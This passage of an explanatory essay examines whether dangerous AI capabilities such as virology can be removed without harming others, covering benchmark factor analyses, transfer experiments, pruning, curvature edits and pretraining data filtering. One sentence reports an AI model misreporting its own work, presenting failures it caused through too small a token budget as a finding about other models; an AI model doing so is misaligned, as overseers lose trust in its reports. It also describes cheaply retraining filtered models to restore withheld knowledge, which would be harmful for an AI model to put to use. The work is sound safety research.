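S is what the model gains from scale, meaning its size and amount of training, while v and w reflect how much effort its developer put into each subject. Across all models, S has a variance of 9, v and w each have a variance of 1, and the three are independent. Each score therefore has a variance of 10, of which 9 is shared, so the two scores correlate at 9/10 = 0.9. By the formula above, the first component accounts for 95% of the variance.

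A larger model might have more room for every subject and store each in a different part of the network. A developer could then delete the part for virology or the part for law without affecting the other subject. Alternatively, S might measure the quality of one piece of machinery that both subjects use. Removing that machinery would ruin both, and removing v alone would barely lower the virology score. The table of scores is the same in either case, so a developer can't determine from it which kind of model they have.

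The correlation also depends on which models are in the table. Among models of similar scale, S might have a variance of only 1. Each score then has a variance of 2, of which 1 is shared, so the correlation drops to 0.5. The first component accounts for 75% of the variance instead of 95%, even though no model has changed.

Comparing models of widely different scale can also hide differences between subjects. Suppose virology and immunology also share a biology component with a variance of 1, and law shares a similar component with other legal subjects. Virology then correlates at 0.91 with immunology and 0.82 with law across all models, but at 0.67 and 0.33 among models of similar scale. The small gap between Epoch AI's figures of 0.79 and 0.68 may therefore understate how much more overlap there is between related subjects than between unrelated ones.

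There is good evidence that scale, or something close to it, produces much of the general factor. In Ilić and Gignac's data, the factor correlated at 0.54 with the number of weights in a model. The number of weights explains only 29% of the factor's variance, but it doesn't reflect how much text a model trained on or how good the text was. In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2025) argues that factor analyses of models often extract little more than a stand-in for model size, because they don't include size as a separate term. When Kearns added it, the fit improved and the dominant factor disappeared. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) found that release date accounted for between 47% and 72% of the variance on each of five well-known benchmarks.

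A high correlation between benchmark scores can be misleading about whether one capability can be removed without weakening others. Among the 591 models, scores in health knowledge correlated at 0.98 with scores in law and ethics. Anyone predicting from that correlation would have expected removing medical knowledge to badly weaken other subjects. Yet Rathi and Radford's data filtering removed medicine without noticeably weakening the subjects they wanted to keep, although their models were small and they used different tests.

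Epoch AI calls the two possibilities a "deep" world and a "contingent" one. In the deep world, a single underlying ability governs all tasks, and all a developer can do is raise it. In the contingent world, each ability takes separate work, but scores still rise together because customers want every ability and companies work on them all. Epoch AI considers the Claude component slight evidence for the contingent world, since Anthropic had concentrated on coding agents and its models hadn't become exceptional at advanced mathematics. It considers heavy spending on specialised training data stronger evidence, though the benefits of such data might still spread to other tasks.

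Restrictions are easier in the contingent world, where a dangerous ability takes separate work to build, because a developer could choose not to do that work. But once such an ability exists, it may still depend on others, and others may come to depend on it.

General scores predict specific ones well, so they can also show how good a restricted model would have been at the target capability without the restriction. If unrestricted models with the same general score average 75% on a virology test and the restricted model scores 30%, the restriction probably accounts for most of the 45-point gap. This comparison works only if the general score excludes virology and closely related subjects, because otherwise the restriction would lower the predicted score too.

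### A general factor that may be weakening

Krakauer assembled scores for 39 models on 14 benchmarks, from GPT-2 in 2019 to the leading models of December 2025. Fewer than half of the possible scores exist, so the main analysis used the 19 models with results on all of five tests, which covered general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics, coding and graduate-level science. The first component explained 90% of the variance in these scores, and 77% after Krakauer removed the steady improvement over time from each test. This correction accounts for release date but not model size, because companies release large and small models in the same month.

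Krakauer then divided the models by period and repeated the analysis on four of the tests, leaving out the science test. The last column of the table shows the 95th percentile for the size of the first component when the scores are shuffled.

| Period | Models | First component | Level to beat |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 79% | none calculated |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 92% | 61% |
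| April to September 2024 | 7 | 80% | 64% |
| From September 2024 | 4 | 64% | none calculated |

Krakauer thinks the general factor was strongest while every company was following the same recipe of larger models and more data, and weakened as they began to specialise, especially once reasoning models arrived, which work through a problem at length before answering. The drop from 92% to 64% is large, but the last figure is based on only four models. Krakauer warns that this is too few for a statistical test and calls the result descriptive. The table shows that even with seven models, one in twenty shuffled sets of scores has a first component of 64% or more, so the same figure from four models is compatible with a strong general factor, a weak one or none.

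The fall from 92% to 80% has more data behind it, but it also has a simpler explanation than specialisation. If the later models were closer together in overall ability, the first component would have shrunk for the same reason as in the virology and law example. Krakauer argues that improvement over time can't be responsible, because models within a period are only months apart. But the earlier period lasted 13 months and included both GPT-4 and Llama 2 70B Chat, the weakest of the 19 models in the main analysis, while the later period lasted six. Ceilings could also have shrunk the first component, since a test can no longer separate models that all score above 90%.

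After removing the first component from the five tests, Krakauer found that seven of the ten remaining correlations were negative, with an average of −0.24. Arithmetic alone produces most of this negative average. The first component gave the five tests nearly equal weights, so what is left of a model's five scores after its removal must add up to roughly zero. Five quantities that add up to zero and vary by similar amounts correlate at −0.25 on average, whatever caused them. The negative average is therefore little evidence for Krakauer's conclusion that gains in one ability come at the expense of others, which would imply that a developer who gave up one ability might even gain in the rest.

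Scores in competition mathematics and graduate science were still positively correlated (0.59), as were scores in school arithmetic and coding (0.53), but arithmetic and graduate science had a strong negative correlation (−0.80). This suggests at least two groups of skills beneath the general factor. It doesn't show that anyone could remove either group, or that a model would improve at one by losing the other.

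### Which models and which tests

Analyses disagree on the structure of language models' abilities, finding three factors, one factor, or a small second dimension alongside the first. The ADeLe Team, researchers who have developed their own set of ability scales, attribute the disagreement to the samples. They argue that factor analysis works for people because human abilities have a stable structure and psychologists spent decades assembling varied tests. Models, however, change every few months, and the usual benchmarks lean towards reasoning and mathematics. An ability produces no factor if nearly all the models in a sample have it or nearly all lack it, so the same ability could produce no factor in 2020, a major one in 2023 and none again in 2026.

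Krakauer's results depend on which tests and models are included. In the five-test analysis, the coding test had a weight of 0.45 in the first component, about the same as the other tests. Adding a sixth test, a harder version of MMLU, left only nine models with complete scores, and coding's weight dropped to 0.20. At that lower weight, coding would look like a fairly separate skill rather than a central part of general ability. Leaving out a single model, DeepSeek V3, turned the direction of the first component by 5.6 degrees, compared with an average of 1.9 degrees for the 19 models.

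This sensitivity is a particular problem for dangerous capabilities. If several companies filter virology out of their training text and others don't, the filtering will make virology an independent factor in the scores, though it might previously have looked inseparable from every other ability.

A general factor that explains 66% of the variance leaves about a third of it unexplained, which allows for a good deal of unevenness in models' abilities. The ADeLe Team therefore go too far when they say it is inconsistent to hold both that models have only one to three underlying capabilities and that their abilities are uneven.

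*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, by Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, instead defines the abilities in advance, with rubrics for 18 scales that cover such things as reasoning, attention and knowledge of different sciences. The researchers rated how much of each ability a question demands, then used 63 tasks to build ability profiles for 15 models. They could predict whether a model would answer a question correctly from the model's profile and the question's ratings, even on tasks they hadn't used to build the profile. Given one question that a model got right and one that it got wrong, the method predicted a higher chance of success on the question it got right in 73% to 85% of cases, depending on the model, compared with 50% for guessing.

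Such a profile could help a developer describe a target capability by breaking a task, such as designing a pathogen, into the knowledge and skills it requires. If two tasks have the same ratings on the scales, restricting one is likely to affect the other. But the scales come from the researchers' rubrics, and two abilities with separate names may still use the same weights in the model.

### Uneven models in 2026

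Recent models with similar overall scores can have different strengths. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 166 on the Epoch Capabilities Index and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164. Astra scored a record 170 in mathematics, but in software engineering it scored 164 to Fable's 167. These gaps are modest but not trivial. When the index was new, a five-point gain went with roughly a doubling in the length of the tasks that models could complete.

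The differences grow when the tasks are less like benchmarks. Epoch AI has tested models on its own staff's work, such as designing graphics and planning research projects, and graded the results by the standards it applies to employees. In November, Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the six models tested met those standards. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, although the two roughly tie on the index.

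An earlier round, reported in *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), gives some idea of what the benchmarks miss. Models did better on clearly defined tasks such as coding and data analysis than on open-ended tasks that require judgment. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was evaluating too small a token budget, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about those models. In the earlier round, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 both scored 65%. If the two rounds are comparable, Anthropic's next model gained 17 points on this work while OpenAI's gained nothing.

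Two models can match in general capability and still differ widely in one kind of work, so the general factor doesn't determine every ability. A company that raises one ability faster than the others has shown that it can add to a model selectively, but it may still be unable to remove that ability without damaging what the model learned alongside it.

Visual perception stands out most clearly from the other capabilities. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., November 2026), a benchmark from Google, tested 18 models on 544 questions that are easy for people, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in groups of four close variants. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try. When given four tries at each variant, they got all sixteen answers right for 86% of the groups, on average. A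 model with 97% accuracy that made its mistakes at random would do so for only about 61% of the groups. The mistakes must therefore cluster on particular questions, which points to lasting gaps in ability more than to occasional slips.

Across all the models, 73% of wrong answers were failures of visual perception, and extra reasoning time helped far less with these than with text. The high share is partly due to the choice of questions, because Kelly and colleagues kept only those that at least one model had already got wrong, and 58% of the final set include an image. Even so, the models failed about twice as often on questions with images as on those without. The same models can do advanced mathematics, so strong reasoning evidently doesn't guarantee reliable perception. Text-only tests like those of Ilić and Gignac couldn't have detected this gap, however many models were tested.

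## Experiments on how skills depend on one another

Researchers can go beyond comparing benchmark scores by changing what a model is trained on and measuring the effect on its other skills. If a narrow skill can't develop without broad ones, developers can't build a harmless specialist by training a model on one subject alone. A model may also become good at a dangerous subject its developer didn't intend to teach it, if training on one subject improves its skill in another.

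### When a narrow skill needs broad training

The best AI systems at mathematics or programming also know a lot about Roman history and cooking. In *On the creation of narrow AI*, Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025) asked whether this breadth is merely convenient or sometimes necessary. They modified the odd-or-even task from the work on the quantization model. In the original task every subtask was independent, but they made some subtasks combinations of others.

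Each input has 64 ordinary bits and four more that act as switches. Each switch is assigned four of the ordinary bits, and when it alone is on, the network has to work out whether their sum is odd or even. When all four switches are on, the network has to do the same for all 16 assigned bits together. The researchers trained 40 small networks on a mixture of the four simple subtasks and the combined one. Within two billion examples, 27 of them had learned the combined subtask, usually in the first 200 million. None of the 40 networks trained only on the combined subtask learned it.

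The combined subtask is hard to learn directly because partial progress doesn't improve accuracy. A network that has found 15 of the 16 bits still does no better than chance, since the last bit can still switch the answer between odd and even. There are also about 490 trillion ways to choose 16 bits out of 64, but only about 635,000 ways to choose four. A network that practises the simple subtasks can find each group of four separately, like the clicking dials on Simon's safe, and then has only four answers to combine.

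Michaud and colleagues call the task fairly contrived, and note that self-driving cars don't need to train on a broad collection of text. Partial knowledge is more useful in most real subjects than it is in this task. Someone who knows most of virology can answer most questions about it, so a network could learn virology gradually from virology texts.

Most developers want to keep the broad skills and lose a narrow one, but the experiment tests the reverse. It gives no evidence that the simple subtasks would suffer if a network were never trained on the combined one. However, the network learned the combined skill quickly once its parts were in place, which should worry developers. If a dangerous skill is a combination of ordinary ones, a model that has all the parts may need little further training to acquire it.

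### Cutting a network down to one skill

Even if a narrow skill needs broad training, a developer could train a broad network and then prune it, deleting the parts the skill doesn't need. Michaud and colleagues tried this on networks that had learned two unrelated combined skills. They ranked the neurons (units that each compute one number) by how much deleting each one changed the loss on the first skill, then deleted the least important neurons first. If the two skills had used separate neurons, this would have removed the second skill and left the first intact.

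In many networks, pruning did not permanently remove the second skill, and some neurons mattered to both skills. Even after the heaviest pruning that still let the first skill recover to 98% accuracy, 1,000 steps of further training often brought back part of the second. In other networks, pruning removed the second skill permanently. All these networks had learned the same task from the same kind of data, and the results differed because of the networks' size and the random numbers that started their training. So chance can partly determine whether a given pair of skills is separable.

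The researchers got cleaner results by first training the network on the skill they wanted to keep, while minimising

loss + λ·Σ‖θ_g‖,

where θ_g is the set of weights attached to neuron g, ‖θ_g‖ is the overall size of that set, and λ controls the strength of the penalty. This penalty tends to push whole neurons to zero instead of shrinking every weight a little. Afterwards, the second skill didn't come back at any level of pruning. But this method keeps one skill and lets everything else go, whereas a developer who restricts a general model wants to remove one skill and keep thousands.

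Michaud and colleagues also pruned a real language model, Llama-3.2-1B, to specialise it in Python code. Pruning and retraining took less data than training a model of the same size from scratch. However, deleting parts at random worked about as well as using a ranking to choose them. In one comparison, the model pruned by ranking took about 5,400 training steps to return to the original Python loss of roughly 1.3, and by then the randomly pruned one had reached 1.301. They therefore found no distinct set of "Python neurons" with this ranking, although a more sophisticated one might reveal them. They didn't test the pruned models outside Python, so it isn't clear whether those models had lost their other skills.

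### Programming and other reasoning

Many developers came to believe that training on code improves a model's general reasoning. In *At Which Training Stage Does Code Data Help LLMs Reasoning?* (2023), a 2.6-billion-weight model trained partly on code beat a 13-billion-weight text-only model on reasoning tests. *To Code, or Not To Code?* (Aryabumi and colleagues, 2024) reported smaller benefits. Adding code improved reasoning in ordinary language by up to 8.2% and world knowledge by 4.2%, in relative terms, while programming scores rose twelvefold. The largest of these models had 2.8 billion weights, according to VentureBeat.

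Other early results were mixed. In *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a model trained on code and then on mathematics solved 15.3% of the problems in MATH, a benchmark of competition mathematics, compared with 13.1% for a model trained on mathematics alone. But the first model had trained on 400 billion more tokens. A model trained on the same code and mathematics mixed in one stage solved only 12.1%. *How Does Code Pretraining Affect Language Model Task Performance?* (2024) found that a higher share of code helped with mathematics and structured output, but could harm other tasks, including some that depend on the structure of language.

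In *What Really Improves Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhao, Fang and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger experiment and reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They sorted about 10 trillion tokens into seven kinds of text, then trained some models on data that included standalone programs and others on data that replaced the programs with more of everything else. The models trained without programs were much worse at programming, but those trained with them scored 14% lower on mathematics, in relative terms. The difference was 23% on MATH and close to zero on simpler school problems.

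The disagreement probably comes from what each group counted as code. Zhao and colleagues removed only standalone programs and kept documents that mix code with explanation, such as notebooks and question-and-answer pages, whereas Aryabumi and colleagues had counted web markup as code. Zhao and colleagues suspect that the mixed documents produced the earlier gains, because they show reasoning step by step. Every model in the comparison was trained on these documents, so the comparison doesn't measure their contribution. In a separate test, the researchers replaced some of the mathematical text with more structured examples, such as worked derivations. Mathematics scores rose by 18% on average, and programming scores fell by only about 1%.

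A developer who wants to withhold programming could leave standalone programs out of the training data. This would weaken programming and might help mathematics, because other text would take their place. But the model could still learn some programming from the mixed documents, and removing those might weaken its reasoning. Programming also involves several skills, which the same data can affect differently. When Zhao and colleagues added mathematical text, scores rose by 37% on competitive programming problems but fell by 17% on a test of reasoning about what a given program does.

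### Mathematics, imitation and reinforcement learning

Since 2025, much of this research has been about how training a model only on mathematics problems affects its other abilities. Researchers mainly use two training methods. In imitation, known in papers as supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to reproduce worked solutions, often from a stronger model. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own solutions, and training makes those that reach the right answer more likely.

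Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, compared the two methods on one model, Qwen3-14B-Base, using the same mathematics problems. These are its average scores, in per cent, on three groups of four tests:

| | Mathematics | Other reasoning | Conversation, instructions and facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 27.7 | 30.2 | 45.7 |
| After imitation | 49.8 | 45.3 | 21.1 |
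| After reinforcement learning | 53.8 | 51.0 | 53.2 |

(The paper prints 60.0 where the table has 51.0, but the four scores behind it average 51.0.) Both methods greatly improved mathematics scores, but imitation more than halved the scores in the last column. Its benefit to other reasoning came almost entirely from one test of planning. Without that test, the average rose only from 36.6 to 37.5 after imitation, compared with 46.2 after reinforcement learning.

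One explanation is that imitation changes the model more than reinforcement learning does. Researchers measure the change with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which compares the probabilities that two models give to each possible next token. A shift from 50:50 to 90:10 between two tokens is a divergence of about 0.37, and a shift from 50:50 to 60:40 is about 0.02. On a test of following instructions, a second imitation model from Huan and colleagues, which had copied shorter solutions, diverged from the original by 0.283, compared with 0.019 for the reinforcement learning model. When asked to write a resignation email, an imitation model filled its reasoning with words such as "Wait" and "Alternatively", which it had learned from the mathematics solutions.

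*RL's Razor* (2025) found that this divergence, measured on the new task, predicted how much a model forgot, regardless of the training method. *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) tested larger models and found that more divergence went with more forgetting on one dataset but often with less forgetting on another. Each correlation came from only six models.

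Later experiments suggest that imitation did badly partly because of how researchers had used it. In *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) reproduced the poor results by training the same base model on a single pass through about 20,000 mathematics solutions. With eight passes, scores outside mathematics first fell, then recovered and passed their starting point. Programming scores rose from 37.5% to 55.1%, and graduate-level science scores from 44.1% to 63.3%. The trained models also became more willing to answer harmful requests.

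Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, point to an unfair comparison between reinforcement learning and imitation. Reinforcement learning usually lets a model learn from several attempts at each problem, eight in their study, while imitation uses one solution. When they gave both methods the same number of attempts, imitation did as well as reinforcement learning on general reasoning. It did better when a tenth of the solutions came from a stronger model and the rest from the model trained with reinforcement learning.

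Practice in mathematics can therefore improve other abilities under either method, but it is less clear what the model gains. In experiments by Hou and colleagues, reinforcement learning on mathematics raised one model's score on MMLU-Pro, a test covering subjects such as law, history and health, from 9.2% to 45.7%. Most of the test's questions have ten options, so the first score is about what random guessing would produce. Mathematics problems can't have taught the model law, so it must already have known a good deal that the first score didn't reflect, perhaps because it didn't give its answers in the expected form. After one kind of imitation, the score was 1.1%, far below guessing, which also suggests a problem with the form of the answers more than with knowledge.

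Ren and colleagues found a more striking case of transfer when they trained models on solutions to Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. This training alone raised a 14-billion-weight model's score from 37.5% to 43.8% in programming and from 44.1% to 53.0% in graduate-level science. The researchers think the model learned general habits from the solutions, such as checking its work and backtracking from dead ends. The effect was weaker in other models. An 8-billion-weight model gained only two points in science, and another rose from 20.9% to 25.3%, about the 25% that guessing would earn on the four-option science test.

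If a model already has some knowledge of a dangerous subject, practice in a harmless one can therefore make it better at using that knowledge. Filtering the reasoning exercises for dangerous content wouldn't prevent this. But *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) found in controlled experiments that reinforcement learning extended reasoning to a new context only if the pretraining data had included at least a little of that context. If the same holds for real subjects, leaving one out of pretraining could keep a model from applying its general reasoning to it, though even a small amount of leftover text might undo this.

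### Separating memorised content from reasoning

In the transfer experiments, researchers gave a model extra practice at one skill and checked whether others improved. Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, instead removed part of a trained model and tested which abilities got worse. Their method relies on curvature, which measures how sharply the loss rises when the weights move in a particular direction. If the weights start at a minimum of the loss, a small move of size δ raises the loss by about ½hδ², where h is the curvature in that direction.

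Suppose one direction matters only for reciting a single passage. Its curvature is 100 for that passage and zero for 999 other texts, so its average is 0.1. Another direction helps with grammar and has a curvature of 1 for every text, so its average is 1. On average, the direction for the memorised passage is ten times flatter, so Merullo and colleagues expected that deleting the flattest directions would remove memorised content and leave widely shared skills intact.

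They couldn't calculate the exact curvature of a model with seven billion weights, so they estimated it from about 20 million tokens of text. For each block of weights W, they recorded the numbers going in and the gradients coming back, which show how changes in the block's output would affect the loss. The main patterns in these two sets of numbers, v_j and u_i, divide the block into simple pieces:

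W = Σ C_ij·u_i·v_jᵀ.

C_ij is the size of each piece, and its estimated curvature is λ_i·μ_j, the strength of its gradient pattern multiplied by the strength of its input pattern. The researchers kept the pieces with the highest curvature until these made up 60% of the total, and deleted the rest. They did this in three of the 32 layers of the open model OLMo-2 7B, and then repeated a range of tests:

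| Type of task | Share of the original score kept |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Answering questions with the source text supplied | 93–99% |
| Answering questions from memory | 74–86% |
| Mathematics | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorised passages | 3–16% |

The model could still reason after an edit removed much of its memorised content. Its score on evaluating logical expressions rose slightly, from 76% to 81%. However, the edit weakened the model's general performance, raising its loss on ordinary text by about 0.18.

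Arithmetic got worse along with memorisation. Accuracy on school word problems dropped from 67.5% to 44.7%, often because the model calculated wrongly. In one problem about sheep, the edited model wrote out the same reasoning as the original, then added 20, 80 and 160 and got 220 instead of 260. Merullo and colleagues can't tell whether the model had memorised many sums or calculates with precise mechanisms that few other tasks use. Either way, arithmetic relied on different weights from logical reasoning, although people tend to think of the two as related.

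The edit impaired recall of rare facts more than recall of common ones. Accuracy at naming a company's chief executive fell by 78%, while accuracy at naming a country's largest city barely changed. This supports the theoretical expectation that isolated facts are easier to remove than widely useful skills. However, the method can't target one subject, and Merullo and colleagues don't claim that it removes memories permanently, since further training may restore them. Like the filtered models of O'Brien and colleagues, the edited model could still use facts supplied in the prompt.

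### The virus-shell test

In June 2026, Anthropic described a test that makes it harder to say what a developer should withhold. Models had to predict how a genetic change would affect the assembly of the outer shell of adeno-associated viruses, which carry the genetic material in some gene therapies. Anthropic hadn't explicitly trained its models to do this, but its Mythos-class models, which include Fable 5 and Mythos 5, beat protein language models (AI systems built specifically for work on proteins). Anthropic says they did so by biological reasoning alone, and warns that the same ability could help someone design a dangerous virus.

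The answers came from unpublished candidates developed by Dyno Therapeutics, so the models are unlikely to have memorised them. But a model not explicitly trained for a task may still have been trained on a lot of text about it, and Anthropic's description doesn't rule out that the training text included published research on AAV shells. Protein language models may also be a fairly weak comparison, since a model trained on thousands of measurements of this particular shell would be harder to beat.

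If the skill does come from general reasoning and public facts, though, there would be no practice examples to leave out of training. Weakening the model's general reasoning would make it much less useful for everyone. Removing virology from pretraining might work, if the model can't work out the missing material by reasoning, but it would also make the model useless for gene therapy. It would protect best against people who know little, since an expert could put the missing facts in the prompt. The other option is to leave the model as it is and control which requests it answers, as Anthropic did with Fable 5.

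A good reply to this pessimistic argument is that much expert know-how depends on specialist data, such as unpublished measurements and records of what failed in the laboratory, and not just on general reasoning and public facts. Anthropic itself calls shell assembly the simplest viral trait to predict in this setting, so success there doesn't show that a model could predict harder traits by reasoning alone. If harder tasks depend on specialist data, a developer could leave that data out without weakening the model much in other subjects, because few of them use it.

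The strength of this reply depends partly on what tools the model has. In the same announcement, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5, using protein design software and no human help, matched or beat skilled people at designing proteins and produced strong candidates for nine of 14 targets. Such software can contain specialist knowledge that the language model lacks. In another project, with only high-level human guidance, Mythos 5 assembled data on millions of cells from 138 species and trained its own specialist model, which outperformed one recently published in *Science*. Leaving specialist data out of a model's training is therefore not enough if the model can find the data or use a tool built from it. The reply is strongest for unpublished data and for experience that nobody has written down.

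A more direct test would give the shell task to two versions of the same model, one of them trained without any virology. If both did well, the skill would depend mostly on general reasoning. If the version trained without virology failed, the skill would depend on knowledge that a developer can leave out, and adding facts to that version's prompt would show how easily a user could put the knowledge back.

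## Leaving subjects out of the training data

Several groups have run this kind of comparison, though not on the shell task. They trained two versions of a model, one without text about a particular subject, and gave both the same tests. The results are the most direct evidence of how much an ability depends on text about its own subject and how much it depends on the rest of the training text.

### How a filter works

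To filter a subject out of the training data, people or a capable model first label a sample of documents as belonging to the subject or not. The developer uses this sample to train a classifier, a small model that scores every document in the full training text. The developer then removes documents that score above a chosen threshold and trains the main model on the rest, often adding other text to keep the total the same. Comparing this model with an otherwise identical one trained on the unfiltered text shows how filtering affected target, neighbouring and general capabilities.

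A higher threshold spares more harmless documents but misses more of those about the target. Recall is the share of target documents that the filter removes, and precision is the share of removed documents that are about the target. Suppose that 10,000 of a million documents are about the target, and a filter has 98% recall and 44% precision. It removes 9,800 target documents along with about 12,500 harmless ones, and misses the other 200 target documents.

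O'Brien and colleagues measured those two rates for the first stage of the filter in *Deep Ignorance*. They used a language model to extract 6,178 technical terms from papers on risky biology, then flagged every document that contained at least two of them. This removed 8.42% of the documents in the main body of training text. In a second stage, used only for some of the text, a classifier restored flagged documents that looked harmless. Removing only the documents that the classifier rated more likely than not to be about the target would have cut 0.94% of the main text. If the classifier was roughly right, about eight in nine of the documents that the word list removed were harmless. Running both stages takes less than 1% of the computing needed to train the model.

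### What the filtered models lost

O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens each and tested them on WMDP-Bio, a public multiple-choice test of knowledge related to bioweapons but fairly harmless in itself. The test is easy to game, since always choosing the longest answer scores 46%, so the researchers dropped the questions that three other models could answer from the options alone. In a second version, they presented each option separately and checked which one the model assigned the highest probability. Guessing would score about 25% on either version.

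| Filter | Biology, options shown | Biology, options not shown | Average of four general tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.1% |
| Word list throughout | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
| Word list, with the classifier added for the last stage of training | 34.0% | 26.8% | 57.9% |

Without the answer options, the filtered models scored about as well as guessing. With the options, they kept roughly half of their lead over guessing, perhaps because they could still rule out implausible answers. The average score on general tests hardly changed, and O'Brien and colleagues found no net loss outside biology. Losing the harmless documents that the filter removed evidently had little effect on what these tests measure, but the tests are broad, and a biologist using the model might notice the loss more.

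The filtered models also resisted retraining on up to 305 million tokens of scientific papers about the excluded subject. That is more than ten times as much as the methods that alter a finished model withstood in O'Brien and colleagues' comparison, but only about 0.06% of the original training text. In a later study of protein models, *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026), Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues treat 305 million tokens as the amount needed to recover the lost performance and estimate the computing cost at about $50. O'Brien and colleagues concede that anyone who can run a hundred steps of retraining can run thousands. They think the text may be harder to get than the computing power, since the WMDP tests and datasets cost over $200,000 to make.

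Anthropic ran a similar experiment with data on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) report that filtering reduced a medium-sized model's score on harmful questions from 33.7% to 30.8% (each ±0.4 points). Guessing would score 25%, so the model lost a third of its lead over guessing. Its scores on prose, code and general knowledge didn't fall significantly. Filtering too aggressively mainly hurt the model's performance in ordinary chemistry and biology.

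The one-third reduction is only 2.9 percentage points, because the unfiltered model scored less than nine points above guessing. The experiment therefore can't show what filtering would do to a model that knows the subject well. It also suggests that a classifier's results on test documents may not predict how well it filters training data. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, working from written instructions, did best on labelled test documents, but when the researchers added it as a second check on what to remove, the resulting model scored slightly higher on weapons questions than the unfiltered one. They suspect that the test documents, which language models had written, were too unlike real training text.

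### Removing tokens instead of documents

Filtering training data by document removes harmless text and leaves some unwanted text behind. If a news report about a war contains two sentences about a disease, the filter must either remove the whole report or keep those sentences. Rathi and Radford found that their classifier flagged 18% of documents as medical, although only half of the tokens in those documents were medical. Yet about 77% of all documents contained at least one medical token.

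To label individual tokens, the researchers used a tool that breaks a language model's activations down into features with recognisable meanings. They chose 600 medical features and marked a token as medical if it strongly activated at least two of them. They then extended the label to neighbouring tokens that showed some medical activation, to catch whole phrases such as "insert the catheter" rather than just "catheter". Labelling the full training text this way would have taken too much computation, so they used the labels they had to train a small classifier. It uses the text on both sides of each token, because a word like "virus" can refer to medicine or computer security.

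Rathi and Radford then tried two ways of leaving out the marked tokens. The first kept them as context but didn't train the model to predict them. The second replaced them with a placeholder, and this method produced the 7,000-fold slowdown in medicine. They also trained models with 521 million weights at many thresholds that removed 3% to 50% of all tokens. For the same damage to medicine, filtering by token consistently did less damage to biology.

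Token filtering slightly lowered scores on biology exam questions and had no effect on scores in other sciences or the humanities. When the models wrote free answers to common health questions, another AI model judged the token-filtered models' answers correct at most a tenth as often as the unfiltered model's. One token-filtered model answered that adults usually get botulism from bullying, peer pressure and social media.

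The slowdown grew with model size, which may sound as if larger filtered models know less medicine. In fact they know more, but they improve more slowly than unfiltered ones. If medical loss falls in proportion to C^(−a) for unfiltered models and C^(−b) for filtered ones, where C is training compute and b is smaller than a, the slowdown grows in proportion to

C^(1 − b/a).

With made-up values of 0.05 for a and 0.03 for b, every thousandfold increase in compute makes the slowdown about 16 times larger, while the filtered model's medical loss keeps falling. As compute grew, filtering left these models further behind their unfiltered counterparts but didn't stop them from improving. A developer who worries about an absolute level of danger would need to know when the filtered model will reach it, which can't be determined from the slowdown alone.

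Filtering also has to begin early. When Rathi and Radford left the first 40% of training unfiltered, filtering became about ten times less effective. Even a small increase in the rate of labelling errors also weakened the filter considerably.

### Why a filtered model can still learn to refuse

Developers may want a model that knows nothing about a subject, such as botulism, and also declines to discuss it, because a confident wrong answer isn't useful. Leaving the subject out of the training data might make refusal harder, since a model has to recognise a subject to refuse it. Earlier studies found that models trained on less toxic text were worse at recognising toxicity.

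Rathi and Radford tested this by training their largest models to refuse health questions and answer ordinary ones. The model trained with placeholders refused new health questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model and was no more likely to refuse ordinary requests. The model trained without medical documents refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones.

Their explanation is that the token-filtered model had an easier distinction to learn. Its training data contained ordinary words billions of times and medical words hardly ever, so it only had to separate the familiar from the unfamiliar. Toxic text is different because it consists mostly of ordinary words combined in unpleasant ways. The explanation would also account for the document-filtered model's failure, because the documents that its filter left in contained plenty of medical words.

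It also predicts a weakness that Rathi and Radford found in filtered models. These models could tell medicine from other subjects almost as well as unfiltered ones, but were much worse at telling neurology from infectious disease. A developer could therefore teach such a model to refuse all medical questions, but would struggle to teach it to answer questions about strokes while refusing questions about epidemics.

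### How much the neighbours lose

The slight loss in biology depends on how Rathi and Radford defined medicine. Their definition included virology, immunology and human physiology, so "biology" meant only the remaining topics. Removing medicine would have removed most of what a vaccine researcher needs.

A second experiment suggests that filtering out medicine may harm the remaining biology more than exam scores show. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) repeated both kinds of filtering on models with 113 million to about one billion weights. They measured loss on the text of the correct answers, which can rise well before a model starts to choose wrong ones. Loss on biology questions rose a quarter to a third as much as loss on medical questions. The ratio was nearly the same for document and token filtering, so by this measure token filtering removed more medicine but was no more selective.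 For the largest models, loss on general questions rose less than an eighth as much as loss on biology questions.

Glarou and Jaggi also measured how many tokens of medical articles a filtered model had to train on to match the unfiltered model's loss on such articles. For the largest model, it took 100,000 tokens after document filtering and 230,000 after token filtering, compared with the roughly 20 billion tokens it had already trained on. Applying the unlearning method RMU to the document-filtered model raised its figure only to 150,000.

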